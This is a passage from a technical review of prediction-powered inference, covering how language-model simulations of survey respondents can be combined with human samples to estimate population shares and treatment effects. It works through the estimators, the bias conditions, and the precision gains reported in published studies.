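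Predictions are worth buying only if ρ exceeds 2√γ/(1 + γ), where γ is the cost of a prediction divided by the cost of a human participant. Below that threshold, ppi_py outputs a design with only human participants. At the prices above, the threshold is 0.09. If a prediction costs 10 cents, as it might with a long interview transcript in every prompt, the threshold rises to 0.28, and a simulator with ρ = 0.3 lowers the standard error by only 0.4%. A richer profile is therefore worth using only if it raises ρ enough to offset its added cost.

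*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, a software tutorial by van Loon and Kanopka (2026), gives a much more favourable example with the same budget and prices. The example estimates the effect of a persuasive message. The expected standard error is 0.0595 with 1,000 people and no predictions, and 0.0439, or 26% lower, with PPI++, 960 people and 20,000 profiles. But the tutorial uses artificial predictions, which correlate with the outcomes at about 0.77 for people who see the message and 0.64 for those who do not. Its split between people and profiles is close to the table's row for a correlation of 0.7. A researcher whose simulator achieves a correlation of 0.3 should expect the 3% gain.

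Sometimes the size of the auxiliary file is fixed, as when it consists of a newsletter's subscribers. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives formulas for the number of human responses needed in that case. With a large file, the human sample can shrink by a fraction of about ρ². For example, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in belief from 30% to 25% requires about 1,248 people per group without predictions, and about 1,136 with predictions at ρ = 0.3.

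For yes-or-no predictions, Chen and colleagues show how to calculate ρ from a simulator's error rates. Suppose 30% of readers believe the claim, and the simulator correctly identifies 60% of believers and 80% of non-believers. It then predicts 74% of readers' answers correctly, and its correlation with those answers (ρ) is 0.39, which reduces the human sample needed by about 15%. A simulator that always predicted disbelief would be correct for 70% of readers but would not reduce the sample needed.

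Researchers usually have to estimate ρ from a pilot study, and small pilots give imprecise estimates. The tutorial's suggested workflow starts with 100 people. If their responses correlate with the predictions at 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.11 to 0.47. Across that range, the gain under the budget above goes from almost nothing to nearly 10%.

### Estimating a treatment effect

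Suppose the news site wants to know whether attaching a correction to the article reduces belief in the false claim. The researcher randomly assigns 200 readers to the original article (the control arm) and 200 to the corrected version (the treatment arm). If 30% believe the claim after reading the original and 20% after reading the correction, the estimated average treatment effect is −10 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.21/200 + 0.16/200), or 4.3 points. That is nearly twice the standard error for a single share estimated from all 400 people, so experiments need extra precision even more than surveys do.

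In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), the predictions serve as additional measurements within a randomised experiment. The accompanying software offers seven estimators. Write Y₁ and Y₀ for a person's responses to the corrected and original versions, and f₁ and f₀ for the model's predictions of them. For each arm d, define

A_d(λ) = (mean response in arm d) + λ × (mean f_d in the file − mean f_d in arm d).

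This is the tuned PPI estimate of the average response to one version. The estimators differ in their weights and in whether the two arms share the profiles in the file.

| Estimator | Formula | Profiles in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | A₁(0) − A₀(0) | None |
| GREG | A₁(1) − A₀(1) | Separate for each arm |
| PPI++ | A₁(λ) − A₀(λ) | Separate for each arm |
| Doubly tuned (D-T) | A₁(λ₁) − A₀(λ₀) | Separate for each arm |
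| Difference in predictions (DiP) | A₁(1) − A₀(1) | Shared, two predictions each |
| DiP++ | A₁(λ) − A₀(λ) | Shared, two predictions each |
| Doubly tuned DiP | A₁(λ₁) − A₀(λ₀) | Shared, two predictions each |

GREG here means the original PPI estimator with λ = 1, although survey statisticians use the name for a version with a fitted slope. All the estimators that use predictions have a separate rectifier for each arm, so they avoid the bias that Mozer found when researchers apply one pooled correction to two groups. PPI++ shares only the weight λ between the arms, and sharing it cannot bias the estimate.

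Using the same weight in both arms can reduce precision, though. Suppose the predictions have variance 0.09 in both arms and correlate with responses at 0.4 for the original article but only 0.1 for the corrected one. With a large file, the best separate weights are 0.61 and 0.13, and they reduce the variance of the estimated effect by 9.5%. The best common weight, 0.37, reduces the variance by only 6.7%, because it is too high for the corrected article and makes that arm's average less precise than it would be without predictions.

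The difference-in-predictions estimators ask the model how each profile would respond to both versions. Suppose the researcher can afford 10,000 predictions for the file. GREG uses 5,000 profiles for each arm, and the file contributes

Var(f₁)/5,000 + Var(f₀)/5,000

to the variance of the estimate. DiP uses 5,000 profiles for both arms, and the file contributes

Var(f₁ − f₀)/5,000 = [Var(f₁) + Var(f₀) − 2 Cov(f₁, f₀)]/5,000.

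A credulous reader is likely to have a high prediction for both versions, and subtracting one prediction from the other removes this common part. If the two predictions have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, DiP reduces the file's contribution to the estimate's variance by 80%.

The overall gain is much smaller because the file contributes only about 2% of GREG's variance in this experiment, with ρ = 0.4 in both arms. The rest comes from the 400 people, and DiP can't reduce that part because each person reads only one version. In the tutorial's $5,000 example, the expected standard error is 0.0438 for DiP and 0.0443 for GREG.

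Because the arms share a file, the best weight for one arm depends on the weight for the other. The software's manual, *Package {mixedsubjects}* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), describes the solution as a pair of linear equations. With n₁ people in the treatment arm and N shared profiles, the first is

λ₁ Var(f₁)(1/n₁ + 1/N) − λ₀ Cov(f₁, f₀)/N = Cov(Y₁, f₁)/n₁,

and the second swaps the arms. As N grows, the term that links them vanishes and each weight becomes an ordinary regression slope. For all the tuned estimators, the software chooses the weights on one part of the human sample and applies them to another, as Mani and colleagues recommend.

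Some experiments can collect both responses from the same person, for example by asking readers about the claim before and after they see the correction. Chen and colleagues show that the relevant correlation is then between the real change, Y₁ − Y₀, and the predicted change, f₁ − f₀. A simulator may predict very well who believes the claim but be unable to predict who will change their mind, in which case it would add nothing in this design.

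### Why the prediction must not depend on the treatment

PPI adds no bias because the mean of f₁ in the file and the mean of f₁ in the treatment arm have the same expected value. Random assignment guarantees this when the predictions use only information that the treatment could not have changed, such as a reader's age or earlier survey answers. The guarantee fails if the prompt includes something the reader did after seeing the article.

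The tutorial's own example shows how large the resulting bias can be. It generates artificial outcomes with an average of 0.3 in the treatment arm and 0 in the control arm, so the true effect is 0.3. It then creates both predictions from the outcome each person actually had: f₁ is 0.6 times that outcome plus noise, and f₀ is 0.5 times that outcome plus noise. The predictions in the file come from artificial outcomes in the same way, with half the profiles in each arm. The expected value of the DiP estimate follows in four steps:

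1. The average outcome in the file is 0.15, so f₁ averages 0.09 and f₀ averages 0.075. The difference is 0.015.
2. In the human treatment arm, the outcome averages 0.3 and f₁ averages 0.18, so the rectifier is 0.12.
3. In the human control arm, the outcome and f₀ both average 0, so the rectifier is 0.
4. The expected estimate is 0.015 + 0.12 − 0 = 0.135, less than half the true effect.

The problem is in the first two steps. The average of f₁ is 0.18 among treated people but 0.09 in the file, because the tutorial built the predictions from outcomes that the treatment had raised. GREG, PPI++ and the doubly tuned estimator avoid the bias here because they compare treated people only with profiles in the file's treatment arm, where f₁ also averages 0.18.

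In the tutorial's single run, the DiP estimate is 0.145, with an interval from −0.046 to 0.337. This interval contains the true effect of 0.3, but over many repetitions only about 65% of the intervals would. The tutorial's budget tool still recommends the doubly tuned DiP estimator for these data, because it compares estimators only by variance. With the recommended 970 people, the bias would be about three and a half standard errors, and the interval would rarely contain the true effect.

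The example breaks one of the tutorial's stated assumptions, that predictions do not use the observed outcomes. A real study could make a similar mistake that is harder to notice. For example, the prompt might include how much each reader said they trusted the article after finishing it. If the correction reduces belief by reducing trust, the predictions will already contain part of the correction's effect. A simple safeguard is to generate both predictions for every participant before assigning anyone to an arm.

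### Is ordinary regression enough?

*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) argues that randomised experiments need no new estimators to use a model's predictions. Researchers have long used regression adjustment to account for participants' pre-treatment characteristics, and they can treat the predictions as another such characteristic.

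No separate auxiliary file is necessary. The model can predict both responses for all 400 readers, and the average over all of them replaces the average over the file. The adjusted mean for the treatment arm is

(mean response in the arm) + β₁ × (mean f₁ among all participants − mean f₁ in the arm),

and the control arm has the same formula with its own slope, β₀.

With β = 1, this is the untuned estimator. The ratio of its variance to the unadjusted variance in each arm is

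Var(Y − f)/Var(Y).

If the researcher rescales the predictions to have the same variance as the responses, then Var(Y − f) = 2 Var(Y) − 2ρ Var(Y), and the ratio becomes

2(1 − ρ).

This is below 1 only when ρ is above 0.5. At ρ = 0.3 it is 1.4, so using the predictions increases the variance by 40%. The threshold is lower when the predictions vary less than the responses. It is about 0.33 with the variances of 0.09 and 0.21 from the running case.

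Regression instead estimates the slope β that minimises Var(Y − βf). This is the tuned λ for a very large file, so the ratio is the same as for power tuning:

Var(Y − βf)/Var(Y) = 1 − ρ².

This ratio cannot exceed 1. If the predictions are useless, the slope approaches zero and the estimate approaches the plain difference in means. Arbour and colleagues call this the "do no harm" property and note that some variants of PPI lack it.

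The contrast applies to the original PPI with λ = 1. Tuned PPI has the same property in large samples. In small samples, having to estimate the slope makes regression less precise, similar to what Mani and colleagues found for PPI++.

Arbour and colleagues also report a simulation in which the untuned estimator lost precision as the model's predictions became uniformly too high. This result is hard to reconcile with the estimator's formula, in which a constant added to every prediction cancels out when the number of people in each arm is fixed.

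Regression adjustment can also go wrong if a researcher adds a single column containing each person's predicted response to the version they read, because that column depends on the treatment. Suppose the true effect is −10 points, the simulator predicts −20, and the slope on the predictions is 0.6. The regression would attribute 0.6 × (−20) = −12 points to the predictions, so the estimated effect would be +2.

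To avoid this, the researcher must subtract the average f₁ of all participants from each f₁, and do the same for f₀. Arbour and colleagues' formula for the adjusted means does this correctly, but their description of the regression subtracts each arm's average instead. This cancels the adjustment, so the estimated effect is exactly the difference in means, but the usual standard error still shrinks as if the adjustment had worked. Their published estimates match the unadjusted ones to the last printed digit, as they would if computed this way.

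Another shortcut fills in each person's missing response with a prediction. The estimated effect is Y − f₀ for a treated reader and f₁ − Y for a control reader. Arbour and colleagues warn that this "digital twin" estimator is biased unless the predictions are right on average. Suppose the simulator predicts 42% belief for the original version and 22% for the corrected one, while the actual rates are 30% and 20%. The estimated effect is then 20 − 42 = −22 points for treated readers and 22 − 30 = −8 points for control readers. The average of the two is −15, but the true effect is −10.

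More elaborate adjustments are possible. In *Can language models boost the power of randomized experiments without statistical bias?*, Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025) use a calibration of the predictions that can differ between kinds of participants. This could help if a simulator predicts younger readers' responses well and older readers' badly. Arbour and colleagues also suggest adjusting for f₁ and f₀ together, and for other characteristics measured before treatment. For yes-or-no outcomes, they recommend a graded prediction. The researcher can get this from the probability the model assigns to the word "yes" or from the average of 10 to 20 sampled answers.

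### When a separate file still helps

If the estimand is the average effect among the 400 participants themselves, an auxiliary file adds nothing, because the researcher already has predictions for all of them. If the estimand is the effect in the whole population, the adjusted estimate has a variance of roughly

Var(Y₁)(1 − ρ₁²)/n₁ + Var(Y₀)(1 − ρ₀²)/n₀ + Var(β₁f₁ − β₀f₀)/n,

where n is the total number of participants. The last term reflects differences between people in the predicted effect of the correction. A file can reduce only this term, by averaging those predicted effects over more profiles. If the simulator predicts the same effect for everyone and the slopes are equal, the term is already zero.

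In the running experiment, with ρ = 0.4 in both arms and a correlation of 0.8 between f₁ and f₀, regression adjustment makes the estimate from 400 people as precise as an unadjusted estimate from about 467. An unlimited file would raise that number to 476. A small file can give a less precise estimate than no file if the researcher uses it in place of the participants' own predictions. With 200 profiles per arm, the doubly tuned estimator reduces the variance by 8%, while regression without a file reduces it by 14%.

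Arbour and colleagues are largely right that regression is enough for a typical experiment. With PPI, a mixed-subjects design still estimates the human effect because PPI's adjustment has an expected value of zero, as Hullman and colleagues, who include Broska, also explain. Arbour and colleagues therefore go too far in suggesting that the design estimates an average effect over a mixed population of humans and simulated people. That would be true if the researcher pooled human and simulated responses as equals.

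The file matters much more when the experiment has only one arm. A researcher estimating what share of the country would believe the original article has only one group of readers. The model must also make predictions for other people so that the researcher can compare the group's average prediction with theirs.

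## What must be true for the guarantee to hold?

The guarantee covers a procedure in which a researcher fixes one estimand, a simulator, and a way of drawing the human sample and the auxiliary file. If the researcher reran the whole study many times with new people and new profiles, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The share gets closer to 95% as the samples grow, regardless of how good the simulator is.

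In the running case, the interval went from 24.7% to 33.0%. If the survey were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals produced by this method would contain the true share, but this particular interval either contains it or does not. The repetitions would all use the same article, question wording and survey month, so the interval does not account for how the result might change if any of these were different.

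Song and colleagues list three conditions for the original method: both sets of people come from the same population, the simulator learned from outside data, and every profile is complete. Gaps in the profiles are easy to notice, and newer versions of PPI can handle them. Song and colleagues call the other two largely untestable and advise researchers to justify them through study design. In practice, a researcher also needs a large enough sample, answers that really come from people, and a plan made before seeing the results.

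### The same population

A mismatch can enter through the file or through the human sample. If "source" means the population the researcher actually drew from, the bias of tuned PPI is

λ × (average f in the file's source − average f in the target population)

\+ (average of Y − λf in the sample's source − average of Y − λf in the target population).

Suppose the profiles in the running case come from a group slightly more credulous than the country's adults, so their average prediction is 0.05 too high. With λ = 0.59, the estimate shifts by 0.029, which is 1.4 standard errors, and coverage falls from 95% to about 71%. The untuned estimator shifts by the full 0.05, and its coverage falls to 38%. More human answers lower coverage further, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. With 1,600 people and the same file, coverage is about 30%.

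Invented personas can easily cause such a shift. If a language model writes the 10,000 profiles, the file reflects the mix of people the model tends to produce. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a study in which simulated opinions drifted further from human ones as a language model wrote more of each persona. Real profiles can cause problems too if the two sets of prompts differ. A simulator given a long questionnaire for the human sample but only census facts for the file may produce different average predictions for identical people. Wei and Zhu, who used a large census survey as their file, therefore require compatible profile variables in both sources and weight each source according to its own sampling design.

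A researcher can check part of this condition by comparing the average prediction in the file with the average in the human sample. In the running case, the difference has a standard error of 1.5 points, so a 5-point mismatch would be statistically significant in about 90% of studies. A 2-point mismatch would be significant in only 26%, but it does less harm, lowering coverage to 91%. The comparison will miss any difference that doesn't show up in the predictions. For example, members of an online panel may trust the news more than other people with the same profile.

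Convenience panels, made up of whoever signed up, bias the human sample. Suppose 20% of younger readers and 40% of older readers believe the claim, and each group is half of the population. If 80% of the panel is young, the human average is 24% instead of 30%. A simulator that is 10 points too high for both groups predicts an average of 40% in the file and 34% in the panel, so untuned PPI gives the correct 24 + 6 = 30%. With λ = 0.59, the estimate is only 27.5%, because power tuning chooses λ to minimise variance, assuming the panel is representative. If the simulator predicts 40% for everyone, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 24%.

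### Repairing a mismatch with weights

Inverse-probability weighting corrects the estimate whatever the simulator predicts. The researcher divides each person's contribution by π, the probability that this kind of person is in the human sample. In the example, an older panel member counts four times as much as a younger one, which brings the human average back to 30%. The weighting also reduces precision, so 400 people weighted this way give about as precise an estimate as 256 people from a random sample.

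The original PPI paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues covered some cases where the difference between the populations is known. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2025) covers the more common case, where the researcher has to estimate π from the profiles. In one of its simulations, with about 500 answers, the human average was 10 points too high and its confidence interval never contained the true value. Weighted PPI was off by 0.2 points, and its interval contained the true value 96.5% of the time.

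In the same simulation, ordinary PPI was off by only 0.4 points and had 95% coverage, so the weights hardly mattered. This is probably because Datta and Polson's artificial predictor made almost correct use of the variable that determined who answered. Its errors were therefore about the same in the sample and the population, like those of the simulator that was 10 points too high for both age groups. The weights would have much more error to correct if a language model misjudged older readers.

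Weighting depends on an assumption of its own, that people with the same recorded profile are equally likely to answer whatever their answer would be. The model for π must also be right. Doubly robust estimators relax the second requirement by adding a model m of the human response:

estimate = (mean of m in the file) + (mean of w × (Y − m) in the human sample),

where w is the weight. The formula from Tigre and Souto shows why two imperfect models can be enough. For a given kind of person, the bias is

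(1 − π/π̂) × (m − true average response),

where π̂ is the estimated probability. If the true probability is 5%, the estimate is 4%, and m is 4 points too high, the bias is −0.25 × 4 = −1 point. If either model is exactly right, the bias is zero.

In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to ratings of chatbot conversations. A language model played raters with given characteristics, and its ratings became one input to m. The human ratings came from a different mix of raters and conversations than the one of interest, and some raters dropped out. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true average, across the conditions they tested.

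| Method | Fully artificial data | PRISM conversations | DICES conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Doubly robust, separate models for the parts of w | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, w estimated directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

PPI++ fails here almost as completely as averaging the human ratings does. Estimating w directly helps because w is a ratio, and when text is an input, small errors in the denominator can produce huge weights. The results for the two sets of real conversations are partly artificial, because Guerdan and colleagues created the mismatch and used GPT-5's ratings as the "human" ones for PRISM.

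All these methods also assume that people with the same profile who see the same text respond alike on average in both populations. The product formula applies only to the estimate, and a valid interval requires additional conditions. In Tigre and Souto's simulations with a correct response model m and a wrong model for π, the bias was negligible but the interval's coverage was only 88% to 94%.

### A simulator that has not seen the answers

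PPI estimates the simulator's average error from the human sample, which works only if the simulator's errors for those people are typical of its errors for everyone else. Fine-tuning on the same 400 answers breaks this condition. In the extreme case, the model memorises all 400, so the rectifier is zero and the estimate is the simulator's uncorrected average for the file. The standard error would be √(0.09/10,000) = 0.003, so the interval would extend 0.6 points to either side of the estimate, even though the estimate could be off by ten points.

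Song and colleagues produced a less extreme version with a model of housing prices. When they used the same observations to train the model and to correct it, the intervals became too narrow. Tigre and Souto report that coverage fell from 90% to 47% as a result.

The simplest repair is to fine-tune on half of the human sample and use the other half for the correction, but this doubles the variance of the rectifier. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Cross-prediction-powered inference*, let every answer serve both purposes through cross-fitting:

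1. Divide the 400 people into ten groups of 40.
2. Train ten models, each on the 360 people outside one group.
3. Have each model predict the answers of the 40 people it has not seen, and calculate the average error over all 400.
4. Have all ten models make predictions for the whole file, and average these.
5. Add the average of real minus predicted responses from step 3 to the average from step 4.

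Cross-fitting measures each model's errors only on data it wasn't trained on, so the estimate remains unbiased. Zrnic and Candès tested the method on the share of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015, using 319 to 957 parcels of land that people had classified on field visits. Cross-fitting gave narrower intervals than either data splitting or the classified parcels alone, and the intervals varied less from one random selection of parcels to another. It requires ten rounds of training, and Song and colleagues warn that any tuning of the model's settings must be done separately within each round.

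Choosing a prompt is a weak form of training. Suppose a researcher tries 50 unrelated prompts, none of which predicts anything, and keeps the one whose predictions correlate best with the human answers. With 400 people, the best correlation will be around 0.12 by chance, which makes the interval less than 1% too narrow. With 20 people, it will be around 0.55, and the interval will be about 16% narrower than the one from human data alone. That interval will contain the true value only about 85% of the time. A researcher with a small sample should therefore choose the prompt using data from a pilot study or an older survey.

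A model that has memorised old surveys does not break this condition. Ludwig and colleagues require that there be no training leakage for prediction, but they do not require this for estimation with a sample of human measurements. Memorising published polls may improve a simulator's predictions, and the simulator is still a fixed rule for turning profiles into predictions. If the researcher draws 400 new people at random, the simulator's average error for them is an unbiased estimate of its average error in the population.

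Memorisation causes bias if the model was trained on the answers of people in the human sample, which can happen when those answers come from a published dataset. Suppose the simulator has memorised the answers of half the human sample and is 10 points too high for everyone else. The rectifier will then average −5 points instead of −10, and untuned PPI will be 5 points too high. Recruiting new participants avoids this problem. The researcher should also use the same model version and settings for the human sample and the file. If the model is updated between the two runs, the rectifier will measure the errors of a different simulator.

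### Enough people for the approximations

The usual interval relies on a normal approximation and treats λ as known, even though the researcher has estimated it. Both approximations improve as the human sample grows, but several hundred people can still be too few when the outcome is rare.

If the predictions are useless, estimating λ only adds variance. Mani and colleagues put the increase at 2/(n − 2) of the human average's variance, where n is the number of human participants, or 11% with 20 people and 0.5% with 400. This assumes a very large file, with each half of the human sample used to estimate λ for the other half.

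The more common practice is to estimate λ from the whole sample and then treat it as known. The estimated variance is then

(1/n) × [Var(Y) − Cov(Y, f)²/Var(f)],

with the variance of Y and the covariance taken from the sample. The subtracted term is a square, so the interval is never wider than the one from human data alone, even if the predictions are random numbers. Mani and colleagues tested this on predictions from AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins. The correlation with the real measurements was 0.81, yet with 20 measurements the nominal 95% interval contained the truth only 87% of the time.

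The small bias from this practice is much less of a worry. Its size is Cov(Y, (f − mean of f)²)/(n Var(f)), so it depends on whether people with extreme predictions respond differently from people with average ones. For moderately skewed predictions in the running case, I calculate a bias of about 0.3 points with 20 people, compared with a standard error of about 9 points.

A researcher who wants a guarantee for small samples can use an interval that does not rely on a normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, requires only that responses be independent and lie between known limits. For 400 yes-or-no answers, it gives a margin of 6.8 points, compared with 4.5 under the normal approximation. For the rectifier of untuned PPI, the margin is 13.6 points, because errors can range from −1 to 1, twice the range of the answers themselves. Sharper bounds exist and can give smaller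 margins.

*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) describes another approach, which adds synthetic data to an existing statistical method and still controls the error rate for any sample size and any data distribution. In its experiments, the combined method did much better than the original when the synthetic data was good, and never did worse.

### Human answers that are human, and that measure the right thing

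PPI treats the human sample's responses as the truth, so it corrects the simulator towards them, including any errors they contain. Some online respondents may now be AI agents that fill in questionnaires for payment. Wei and Zhu cite several warnings that AI-generated content threatens the integrity of surveys, including a 2025 paper by Westwood.

Contamination of this kind can make a study look better than it is. Suppose 30% of the 400 respondents are agents that report believing the claim with exactly the probability the simulator predicts. The agents' average is 40%, so the expected estimate rises from 30% to 33%. Because the agents' answers follow the simulator's predictions, the correlation between responses and predictions also rises, from 0.40 to 0.46, which increases the apparent effective sample size from 473 to 505. An unexpectedly high correlation may therefore be a reason to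 check who answered. No formula can remove the bias unless the researcher can identify the agents, so the problem has to be addressed in recruitment, for instance by verifying identities or interviewing people in person.

Nonresponse has a similar effect. Even if people are invited at random, the sample is distorted when some kinds of people are more likely to decline. Guerdan and colleagues report that 104 of the 1,500 people in the PRISM study completed a background survey but gave no ratings, and that the DICES study excluded 19 of its 123 raters for failing attention checks. If the recorded profiles explain who drops out, weighting can correct the estimate.

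Tuned PPI can't fully correct for nonresponse if people's answers themselves affect whether they respond. Suppose 30% of readers believe a claim, but only 40% of them answer the survey, compared with 60% of those who reject it. Then about 22% of respondents believe the claim. Respondents' predicted answers are also slightly lower on average than those for everyone in the file, so tuned PPI raises the estimate, but only to about 23.4%. In general, tuning recovers roughly a share ρ² of the gap between the respondents' rate and the true rate, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and answers. Here that share is 16%.

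Tigre and Souto measured the effect of missing answers by hiding some of the human answers in two real datasets. In one, Americans had rated the political parties on a scale from 0 to 100. When the chance of hiding an answer depended only on recorded characteristics, the doubly robust estimate was almost unbiased, and close to 95% of the confidence intervals contained the true value. When the chance depended on the answer itself, the estimate was off by more than 5 points, and at most 0.4% of the intervals contained the true value.

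Even if everyone responds, their responses may not measure what the researcher wants to know. Tigre and Souto define the response as what a person would report with a fixed questionnaire, question order and mode of interview, and PPI estimates the average of those reports. If 20% of readers say they would share the article but only 8% would really share it, the interval will be centered near 20%. Ludwig and colleagues advise researchers to first describe the measurement they would use if cost were no obstacle. For sharing, this would be a record of what people did. A small sample of such records would be a better basis for the correction than a large sample of stated intentions.

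### Choices made before the results

The 95% guarantee does not hold if the researcher calculates many intervals and reports only the most striking one. With 20 independent estimands, such as the share of believers in 20 separate groups of readers, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true value is 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, the researcher can use 99.75% intervals, which are 54% wider. Alternatively, the researcher can name the main estimand in advance and describe all other results as exploratory.

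Choosing the simulator after seeing the estimates does limited harm. If a researcher tries ten simulators that each have a correlation of 0.4 with the responses and whose errors are otherwise unrelated, then reports the one that gives the highest share of believers, the estimate rises by about 1.3 points on average and coverage falls from 95% to about 92%. The harm is limited because all ten estimates start from the same human average. Researchers can easily avoid it by choosing the simulator first.

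### Diagnostics for synthetic panels

Tigre and Souto propose a series of checks for companies that use simulated consumers. Each check helps a company decide whether to trust the simulated panel, correct it, or abandon it.

The cheapest check compares the simulated profiles with those of real customers. It calculates the panel's effective sample size after weighting it to match the customers, and a result below 1% of the panel's actual size means abandoning the panel. The second check tests whether different language models rank groups of customers in the same order. The third uses a small human sample to regress real responses on simulated ones within each group. Slopes between 0.5 and 1.5 support using the panel, and a slope with the wrong sign rules it out.

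When Tigre and Souto applied the checks to digital twins of 2,058 Americans, the slopes for grocery purchases were between 0.80 and 0.93. The twins bought in 43.1% of cases and the real people in 44.1%. But for high-income customers, the slopes fell to between 0.21 and 0.28.

The slope is a poor reason to trust a simulated average, though, because it does not change if every prediction is 10 points too high. The simulator in the running case has a slope of 0.61 and could pass this check in every group, even though it puts belief at 40% instead of 30%. Agreement between models is also weak evidence. Three models correctly ranked Democrats, independents and Republicans by how warmly they feel towards the Democratic Party, but their figures for Democrats were 90, 84 and 55, when the human average was 73. A low slope is not a reason to avoid PPI, because tuning gives the predictions less weight.

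The framework for PPI requires three kinds of data to correct for nonresponse: the profile of everyone the researcher invited, a record of who answered, and a prediction for each person invited. A company that buys 200 completed questionnaires usually has no record of who declined, so it cannot estimate anyone's probability of responding. It can use the answers as a human sample only if the seller's recruitment method already makes the respondents representative.

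## How much precision do simulated participants add in practice?

In published tests, language models have mostly added between 1% and 16% to the effective sample size, so 400 readers would give the precision of 404 to 464.

### Surveys

The largest test covers 83 outcomes. Wei and Zhu took 37 opinions from the 2022 General Social Survey (3,544 respondents) and 46 health measures from the 2017 National Health Interview Survey (78,132 respondents). Their auxiliary file was the American Community Survey, which records the age, income, education and occupation of more than three million people. They gave these facts about each person to language models and compared these language models with supervised learners, which are statistical models trained on real answers to the same question.

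For population averages, the best language model added 2.6% to the effective sample size on health and 2.8% on opinions. For the General Social Survey, that is equivalent to about 99 extra interviews. Learners trained on earlier years of the same survey added 12.2% on health and 7.5% on opinions. Learners trained on the current year's answers, with cross-fitting, added 9.8% and 6.5%.

Part of this gap may arise because the language models' predictions vary more. The models picked one of the permitted answers, whereas a supervised learner predicts the average response for a given profile. Wei and Zhu's formula has no λ. If they used it to calculate the gains, power tuning would raise the language models' figures.

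The gain in precision varied widely by outcome. The largest gains were 34% to 36%, for self-rated health, limits on daily activities and minutes of vigorous exercise. In the opinion survey, the largest were 21% to 23%, for computer use, legalising marijuana, home ownership and social class. Income and age predict home ownership well but most political and moral attitudes poorly. The best language model increased the precision of regression coefficients by less than 1% for health and by 1.3% to 3.3% for opinions.

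Most researchers have far fewer respondents than a national survey. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested PPI with 100 human answers to each of three questions: what people ate in the past day (converted to calories), whether they live better than their parents did at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of major decisions. They simulated participants with GPT-4o mini and three small open models, using four methods. Two methods prompted the model, one with only demographic facts about the person and the other with those facts plus a persona that a language model wrote from the person's earlier answers. The other two fine-tuned the model, one on earlier rounds of the same survey and the other on 3,229 other survey questions. The table shows averages over the three questions.

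| Simulated participants | Error of simulation alone | Error after tuned correction | Effective sample size with λ = 1 | Effective sample size with tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic prompt | 56% | 4.3% | −32% | +4.0% |
| Persona prompt | 51% | 5.4% | −36% | +6.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the same survey | 35% | 2.8% | −37% | +1.7% |
| Fine-tuned on other questions | 86% | 3.5% | −43% | +1.3% |

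On the question about living standards, simulation alone did worse than random answers. The four kinds of simulated participants missed the true average by 34% to 50%, while random answers came within 2.3%, presumably because that average lies near the middle of the scale. When the predictions were given full weight, combining them with answers from 100 people gave estimates only as precise as those from 57 to 68 people alone. Tuning the weight removed that loss, and the best result was a gain of 14%, for diet with persona prompts.

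Krsteski and colleagues call the errors in the table "bias", but each error is the distance between the estimate and the truth, as a percentage of the truth. Even an unbiased estimate from 100 people would have some error by this measure. In the running case, the share of believers among 100 random readers would be off by about 12% of its true value on average. The drop from 35–86% to 3–5% is therefore weak evidence that the simulators helped. The average tuned weights were only 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were mostly the human averages. The 100 human answers alone would have had almost the same error, though the main comparison has no row for them.

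This also casts doubt on their advice to fine-tune on the same survey for the smallest error and use personas for the largest gain in precision. If both estimates are unbiased, the more precise one should also be closer to the truth on average. The difference between errors of 2.8% and 5.4% is probably due to chance.

Some of the gains may also be due to chance. Half of the twelve combinations of question and method gained less than 2%. With 100 people, the usual variance formula would show an average gain of up to about 1% even if the predictions were random.

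Krsteski and colleagues also found that gains shrank as the human sample grew from 50 to 200, which they attribute to the improving human estimate. But for a given correlation, the gain depends only on the size of the file relative to the sample. In their design, adding a person to the human sample removed that person from the file, which had only about 600 profiles for the two opinion questions. The gains more likely shrank because the file became smaller relative to the sample and because chance contributed less.

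### Spending human answers on fine-tuning

A researcher could use some of the human answers to fine-tune the simulator instead of correcting for its errors. Krsteski and colleagues tried five ways of splitting 1,000 human answers from the diet survey, using between 10% and 80% for fine-tuning and the rest for correction. The error was smallest with 20% for fine-tuning. Using 80% gave the largest gain in effective sample size, but that gain was very uncertain and the error was larger. They recommend keeping most of the answers for correction.

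With 1,000 human answers, it is probably better to keep them all for the estimate than to use some for fine-tuning. If 200 go to fine-tuning, the remaining 800 must become worth 25% more just to match the original 1,000, which takes a correlation of 0.45 between simulated and human answers. If 800 go to fine-tuning, the remaining 200 must become worth five times as much, which takes a correlation of 0.89. In the main comparison, fine-tuning on the earlier round of the diet survey produced a gain of only 2.8%. Krsteski and colleagues did not test a split with no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes more sense with answers from older surveys, which cost nothing extra, or with cross-fitting.

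They also checked how the correction affects particular groups. They shifted all of a fine-tuned model's predictions by the same amount so that the overall average matched the PPI estimate, then looked at seven groups in the diet survey. The error fell for six of them, for example from 13.9% to 8.7% for men and from 7.8% to 4.8% for Mexican Americans. For women it rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. A uniform shift improves a group's estimate only if the model's original error for that group is in the same direction as the overall error being corrected and is more than half the size of the shift.

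### Experiments

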